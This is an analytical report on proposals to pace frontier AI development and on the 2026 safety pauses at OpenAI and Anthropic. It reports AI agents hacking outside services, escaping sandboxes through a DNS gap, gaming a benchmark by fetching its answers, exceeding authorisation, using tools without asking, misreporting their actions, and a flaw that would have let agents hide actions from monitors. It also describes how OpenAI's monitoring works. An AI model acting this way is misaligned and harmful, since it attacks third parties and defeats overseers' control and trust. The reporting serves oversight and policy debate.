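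Suppose a developer takes 120 days to get from one model to the next, and can't begin work on the next model until a waiting period ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%, taking the developer from three models a year to about two.

Engineers would still get much of their work done during a wait, by themselves or with an older model. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, so a team that lost all such help might still work at about half speed. In that case, a 14-day wait would set the team back only seven days, or 6% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back 30 to 45 days, or 25% to 38%. With an older model, it would lose less time.

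The wait would matter much more if AI systems came to do nearly all the research. Amodei thinks they can't yet build their successors without people but may be able to soon. If the cycle then shrank from 120 days to 30, a 60-day wait would triple it. The wait would also limit how many generations a year could be produced in a chain where each model helps build the next. However fast the work became, the limit would be about 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. This is presumably why Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But 26 generations a year is a lot, so a 14-day wait would offer little protection against the runaway process he fears.

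A developer could weaken the rule by describing capability research as safety research, or by making many improvements that are each too small to count as a significant advance. It might also use an unfinished copy of the model before training officially ends, unless the law forbids that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability work and safety work. Its author, who runs AI coding agents every day, compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions given to such agents. One agent twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. Evaluators inside the company could check how staff use a new model, but only if they can see the company's internal records and have the right to report what they find.

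### A compute budget or a capability threshold

Amodei's last principle for legislation would slow frontier AI development as a whole, and he considered two ways to do it. The law could limit the computing power a company devotes to making AI more capable, or it could forbid the training and use of models above a certain level of ability unless the company has suitable safeguards. UA.News reports that he prefers the second option, with a regulator setting the thresholds. According to Hot Air's summary of the plan, the regulator could block a model that is too capable for its safeguards even if it poses no imminent danger.

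Unlike a cap on a single training run, a limit on capability spending would also count experiments and the computing used to run AI agents that do research. The regulator would need to inspect a company's records of how it used its chips, and companies would argue about borderline projects, such as reinforcement learning that makes a model follow instructions better, which can serve both safety and sales. As algorithms improved, companies could build more capable models within a fixed budget, just as they could under a cap on a single run. However, a company could tell before starting work whether it was within its budget.

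With a capability threshold, a company may not know that its model has crossed the line until too late. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A ban on training past the threshold would therefore require either tests at intervals during training or a forecast of the model's capabilities good enough to justify refusing permission at the start. But a threshold would also give companies a reason to invest in safeguards, since those with strong ones could keep going, and this is probably why Amodei prefers it.

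Dario Amodei has not said where the thresholds should be, and thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't named a concrete measure for setting them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also doubts that the plan's risk reports and tests would have much force, because he can't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use.

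### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 22 November, a week before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Eight days later Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, published a statement calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". In it, OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

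Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N].

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, each negative logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the average is also ln 4 and its exponential is 4. VIPS's *Perplexity* explains the result as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. A perfect predictor would score 1. Because the score depends on an average, a model that gave half the correct tokens a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 would also score 4.

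OpenAI reports log-perplexity, the average before the exponential. Converted back, its figures look like this:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

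Perplexity is an attractive measure to base a pause on because a developer can measure it on the base model, before the later training that brings out particular skills. However, Pachocki writes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what the next range of scores will bring. So perplexity can show that a model is entering a range nobody has seen before, but not whether the model will be dangerous.

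Log-perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total negative log-probability of 60. If one divides the passage into 60 tokens and the other into 75, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. This difference comes entirely from tokenization, but it is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models OpenAI had in 2026. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that a developer can lower the score just by changing the size of its model's vocabulary.

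Scores also depend on the test material. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which most rivals can't see, and a model trained on more code would probably do better on it. Thezvi reports that Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same method of dividing text. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For wider comparisons, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte, which divides the total by the number of bytes of text rather than the number of tokens. That would remove the difference in the example above, but the laboratories would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

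Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. A developer could therefore stay just short of a perplexity limit and make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. No one knows the lowest possible score, and he expects ever smaller improvements to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach it.

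OpenAI's figures also don't measure what it wants to limit, which is how far AI exceeds people. They include no human score, so they show only how much one model improves on another. The company does say that developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is plausible as an early warning that should trigger closer testing, but weak as the only limit. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify who would verify that developers had reached the milestone.

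### What would end a pause

A pause could end on a set date, when developers pass a safety test, when scientists agree that it is safe to continue, or when the public consents.

The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months, and Anthropic's waiting period also has a fixed length. A fixed end date is easy to check, and the pause won't become permanent unless someone keeps renewing it. But work resumes on that date even if nobody has learned anything. Developers can also plan around it. Alaga and Schuett relay advice that developers decide in advance which other projects will use the idle computers. If those projects improve the algorithms for the next model, the pause may delay very little.

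A safety test ties the end of the pause to its purpose. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming should be higher than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. They expect the decision to require some discretion, so it matters a great deal who makes it. A company that judges itself can relax the test when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the danger level it called ASL-4 by the time its models reached the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Both accounts can be true, and together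 they show how a company can reduce a condition to a formality without openly breaking it.

A test can also be impossible to pass. OpenAI wants its first test to check whether people can monitor a model, but it acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If nobody invents a better way to monitor them, the first limit would stay in place permanently. The company seems to accept this, since it says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, which would make a passed test less reassuring.

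The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes scientific consensus and public support conditions for lifting its ban. The ban has no foreseeable end if that consensus has to include both Amodei and a critic like Soares, but a government that can choose which scientists to ask could announce a consensus whenever it wanted. Naming the panel and the required evidence in advance would help, but few people in this debate have said what would change their minds. thezvi criticizes Amodei for not explaining how he would find out that AI can't be built safely.

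Public consent could mean a vote in a legislature, a referendum or even a series of opinion polls. OpenAI calls the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer" but doesn't propose a procedure. A vote would give the decision a legitimacy that no panel of experts has, but it would not show that the technology was safe. Voters might approve the technology to get new medicines or reject it because they feared for their jobs. A vote in one country would also leave out everyone else who shares the risk.

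Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar describes its target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". If the law used those words, a developer could claim that it had learned to control its system and that the ban no longer applied. The dispute over safety tests would then become a court dispute over whether the system met the law's definition.

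Whoever drafts a pause therefore has to decide whether it lapses or continues while people dispute that the condition has been met. Either default gives someone a reason to prolong the dispute, developers if the pause lapses and people who never want the work to resume if it continues.

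## The pauses that companies made in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work for safety reasons, and each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how much delay a competing developer will accept. The table lists the main ones. Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models, which it began releasing in September as GPT-6 Astra.

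| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Research that passed new security checks | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and much Astra research | Smaller training runs and tests | Largest run held until 28 August |
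| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Sales and new releases | At most 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The October release | Work on later models from the same base | Release shelved |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Sales and smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, to January |

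### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, along with four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune (2026). The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype, which OpenAI has since deactivated, according to a later report by Fortune (2026). Because the attack came from inside OpenAI's research systems, the company had to stop research to fix the problem.

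The pause at first covered more than training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that right after the incident the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case to decide what could safely resume.

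OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Agents use tools during reinforcement learning, so it resembles the conditions of the break-in more closely than pretraining does. The post gives no dates for the pause but describes it as already over, so competitors who first heard of it from the post could not have joined it.

A separate worry then extended the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects and the largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. Meanwhile OpenAI trained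 and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved before it risked the large run.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The larger runs that it held back longest were for future versions of Astra. The first version was nearly ready by late August, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released it to a limited set of customers on 3 September. OpenAI had delayed that release too, but less than two months passed between the break-in and the launch of a more capable model.

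### What OpenAI did with the time

Most of the work OpenAI describes was security engineering. Staff put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by a model, cut risky work off from the internet and removed shared services that an agent could exploit. They moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the break-in it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, and many runs in which models used tools went unwatched. The new system has several stages:

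- Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
- If they find something suspicious, they pass it to other AI systems, which examine what the model did and whatever reasoning they can see.
- The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
- If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

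OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can do about a sixth less of this work for as long as the system stays in place. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. The permanent safeguards could therefore slow OpenAI's research more than the pause did, though the 20% applies only to monitored work and varies a lot between tasks.

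OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra behaves much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, modelled on the break-in, the company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without the safeguards used in products, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so a pause of a few weeks in the summer can't explain much of the improvement.

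Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute were less encouraging. The institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (planting malicious code in software other people rely on), according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both the institute's tests and OpenAI's were simulations, but they gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. A model can learn to avoid the misbehaviour behind one well-known incident and still misbehave in other ways.

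### The pause in September

OpenAI's new barriers failed within a month of the large run's restart. On 20 September an agent in training had to identify a person from biographical clues, and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed. It then guessed that its task came from BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information, and downloaded the test's questions from the stored web to look for the answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses.

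The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, Mint reports. The company had said in August that staff should pause work within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could dismiss it. If this alert was top-priority, the monitors worked but staff responded too slowly.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though it could have argued that training was already correcting the problem, since the grader had correctly penalised the agent for what it did.

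The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after it had stopped the affected run, so most work probably stopped for slightly less time. It reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks later.

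During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped from their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on, and its developers have since released a corrected version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

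This episode is the clearest sign that a short pause can improve safety, because OpenAI repaired real weaknesses before it resumed. It also shows how little OpenAI knew about its defences when it restarted the large run in August. It had introduced new safety and security requirements before that restart, but about three weeks later they failed to stop an agent that was only looking for a better search engine.

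METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, found further vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all those affecting the safeguards it used in practice, but the groups had not verified the fixes when they reported their findings on 22 October.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

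While much of its training was paused, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The two decisions had different causes, since the model that reached the internet on 20 September was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to complete long tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it went beyond what it was authorised to do, used outside tools without asking and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off. The model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult, but such persistence can also lead an agent to continue when it should stop and ask.

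Shelving a finished product probably cost OpenAI more in sales than a two-week training pause, and customers could easily see that the model never arrived. But it did not slow research much. OpenAI will train the same base model to behave better and use it for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company therefore loses one round of reinforcement learning but keeps the costly pretraining. Its staff can also continue studying the model, which carries the risks of internal use that came to light over the summer.

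OpenAI also kept releasing other models, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that the company launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the week after the September incident.

### Anthropic's delay

In August Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing. It said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence is hard to reconcile with other events that summer, when some of Anthropic's own agents escaped from test environments and the company paused some of the environments in which its models practise tasks during reinforcement learning.

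Anthropic's larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would begin in January instead of November. The company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. The delay did not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and smaller-scale research continued.

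Moving staff may matter more than the new release date. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay will have lasting effects on safety work and the speed of capability research if they stay there after January, but if they go back, the move will have lasted only a few weeks.

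Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were. Amodei said it was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, which suggests that other developers have a similar number of problems to fix, whether or not they stop training to do it.

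Anthropic's November delay is the only one in the table that did not follow an incident or a bad test result. While OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong and continuing would have been reckless, Anthropic stopped before a training run that had no known fault. A pacing agreement would demand this kind of precaution from everyone.

### How much the pauses cost

Both companies say slowing down hurt them. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November Altman and Brockman said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Neither statement includes a figure, and the loss is hard to estimate from outside because so much work continued.

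Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On those figures, Anthropic's delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. This assumes that the next model arrives a full six weeks late, but research done during the delay could make the training run shorter or better.

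How much a company loses by pausing also depends on what its competitors do in the meantime, and they kept going. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, the month of the break-in, and Google and others kept releasing models in the following months. In November Altman and Brockman published their own proposals on the same day as Amodei's essay, but they did not announce a matching delay. The pauses had a common trigger, agents escaping from tests, but there is little sign that one company's pause led another to stop.

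The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer can stop some of its most advanced work for between two and six weeks, without an agreement, and stay among the leaders. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a testing period before each new model. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could pause for the six months that the 2023 letter requested. No company paused for nearly that long, and a delay long enough for a company to lose its place among the leaders would put much greater pressure on its executives, staff and investors.

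It is even less certain how much the pauses improved safety. An outside group could have run the same escape tests on OpenAI's systems before and after each pause, but the published results come mostly from OpenAI itself. They also mix the effects of the pause with those of work that would have happened anyway. The repairs were real and probably useful, but an agent escaped again in September after weeks of work meant to prevent it, so the number of fixes is a poor measure of how safe the systems had become.

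### Whether the pauses are marketing

A company that says its product is too powerful to release without special care is also advertising it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, written after Amodei's September essay, asks whether the industry's new caution is "a safety pause or a strategic retreat". It argues that scientists sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did when they met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of altering DNA, but that commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

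The timing partly fits this suspicion. A company about to sell shares has good reason to look responsible, especially when its agents have just attacked other people's computers. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% around its November delay, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do the company much harm, though other news may also have moved the price. Several of the pauses also cost little, as marketing tends to, because they did not restrict sales.

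But publicity is a poor explanation for some of the cases. OpenAI described its two-week pause only when it was over, and waited three weeks to report that its September pause had ended. It also had to admit to embarrassing failures to explain why it had stopped. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, and a senior employee said publicly that the model had not met the company's standards.

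Amodei defends Anthropic more broadly, writing that it has at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, to do what its mission required. Outsiders can't check most of those decisions. But a pause may both benefit a company and make its models safer, so the company's motives matter less than whether it would still pause when doing so was expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* made a similar point in August, calling commercial pressure the real test of OpenAI's safety rules. The shelved release is some evidence that OpenAI can keep to its rules under that pressure, but it is only one case, and OpenAI already had another flagship model on sale.

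Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Such an order would take away OpenAI's freedom to decide for itself when to resume, which it kept in all its pauses. The order would also bind only OpenAI. Altman and Brockman complained in November that they already make such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and they want the same standards to apply to every developer.

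## Agreements among American developers

An agreement among the leading American developers would be the most direct way to get the common standards that Altman and Brockman want. There are only a few such developers, they work under one legal system, and several of their chief executives have publicly endorsed pacing. But American competition law makes it legally risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products, even for good reasons, and the federal government has shown little interest in making an exception.

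### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify using two tests.

Agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without examining their effect on the market. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at what the agreement does and why the parties made it, then weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The choice of test would probably decide a case about a pacing agreement, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for companies considering one.

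A pact to slow down looks a lot like an output restriction, because customers would get better models later than they would under competition. The law firm contrasts a promise to slow capability development with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much easier to defend in court, but it leaves out the promise to slow down, which would relieve the pressure to race.

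A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though better pay might have improved the representation those clients got. On this reasoning, developers could lose an antitrust case even if they proved that racing is dangerous.

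David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. Under that doctrine, a restriction gets the gentler test if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. For example, developers that run a shared testing programme might agree not to release a model until its tests are finished. A bare limit on yearly progress would be harder to tie to such a project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the companies limited their options by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with later releases as a side effect.

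A European case suggests which agreements competition law might forbid. Carmakers had worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. They were fined about a billion dollars, according to Clubic. A shared minimum standard for AI safety would leave every developer free to exceed it, but a limit on capability would restrict how far developers could go, as the carmakers' pact did. Unlike the carmakers, who held back something that was good for the public, the developers would say that they were holding back a danger.

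Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September over the alleged slowdown, seeking an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They rely on public statements and have no leaked emails. They argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's September essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

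*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control safety.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. The executives endorsed a direction without saying how fast anyone should go, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, which gives the plaintiffs something to investigate. Even if the suit fails, it gives executives a reason to tell each other less about their plans, and developers who don't know what their rivals intend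 are less likely to hold back.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. That seems right for safety work in general, but the available routes are much less useful for an agreement on the pace of development.

Developers could coordinate through a standards body, which writes technical rules for an industry. A respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, thought such a body might address safety concerns under existing law. It could require certain tests before release, which would delay any company whose model failed them. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures and standards bodies by the rule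 of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The Act also limits damages for those that notify the authorities. Holland & Knight calls this protection only partial. A "standard" that capped yearly progress would still look like an output restriction, and another respondent warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance, and it replies with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for competition law, gives similar advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He also pointed to a 2014 statement in which both agencies said that sharing technical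 information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this approach suits exchanging incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques much better than discussing release dates or the pace of development. A letter also can't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, although a court may find it persuasive.

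The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under section 708, the president or a delegate can bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Participants then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using a law about securing supplies to restrict them would strain the law's purpose, though officials could argue that uncontrolled AI agents threaten the networks on which defence depends. Companies can't use section 708 without the administration's help.

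An exemption written by Congress would be the clearest solution but the least popular. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Mondaq points out that an agency can't create such an exemption by reinterpreting the law. Even Amodei's narrow version might therefore need a vote in Congress. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His predecessor Lina Khan and the former antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter, both Democratic appointees, also saw no need for an exemption.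 Most of the Chamber's experts preferred official guidance.

Finally, Congress could pass a law that slows every developer. The companies would then be obeying the government, so they would need no agreement with each other and no exemption. A law would also bind developers that don't want to join an agreement. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, has argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers won't buy dangerous ones.

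### Embedded evaluators

Someone has to check whether developers keep their promises. Outsiders can learn little about a company's pace from its public releases, since its staff may be using a much stronger model internally. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could compare the official training schedule with what the company's computers are running, and could ask engineers why a project labelled as safety work had made a model better at coding. Each company can also admit such evaluators on its own, which avoids the antitrust problem.

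Anthropic has given six METR researchers access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. If the 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July statement were about a tenth of its staff, there is one evaluator for nearly 900 employees. thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for giving evaluators access, but wrote that the companies had not provided the full access they promised. He attributed this to the trouble and expense of protecting trade secrets, which can matter even to a company with no misconduct to hide.

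Partial access is still useful, as METR and Redwood Research showed when they found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But to certify that nobody at a company is secretly training a larger model, evaluators would need to see the records of all its large computing jobs, including the projects it would most like to keep secret.

Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic, and if they earn far less, they will eventually apply to work at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Amodei compares it to bank supervisors working inside large banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it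 and can impose heavy fines. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

This is a serious problem as long as access depends on the company's goodwill, because evaluators who might lose access have a reason to soften an awkward report. But they don't need the power to stop a training run, because a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise mainly needs an honest account of what the others are doing. A fixed term, independent funding and a guaranteed right to publish would make honest reporting much more likely, and a law could provide all three.

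### From a voluntary accord to legislation

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it for supporting steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord's measures could help outsiders learn what companies are doing, but they don't require anyone to slow development.

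In November he proposed legislation based on five principles. Hot Air, which is very hostile to the plan, gives a useful summary of them:

1. Companies must assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They must disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They also test how well companies protect their model weights. The government can block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk is unacceptable.
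3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, who may work for the government or a licensed private organisation.
4. Companies must wait before using a new model to build more capable ones.
5. A regulator sets capability thresholds and blocks models whose safeguards fall short.

The plan shifts power from the companies to the government. In September Amodei wanted developers to coordinate on limits, with official support where the law required it. The November principles would let a regulator stop a company whether or not its rivals agreed, and Amodei suggested that CAISI set the thresholds. thezvi likes the idea of independently audited risk reports but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough.

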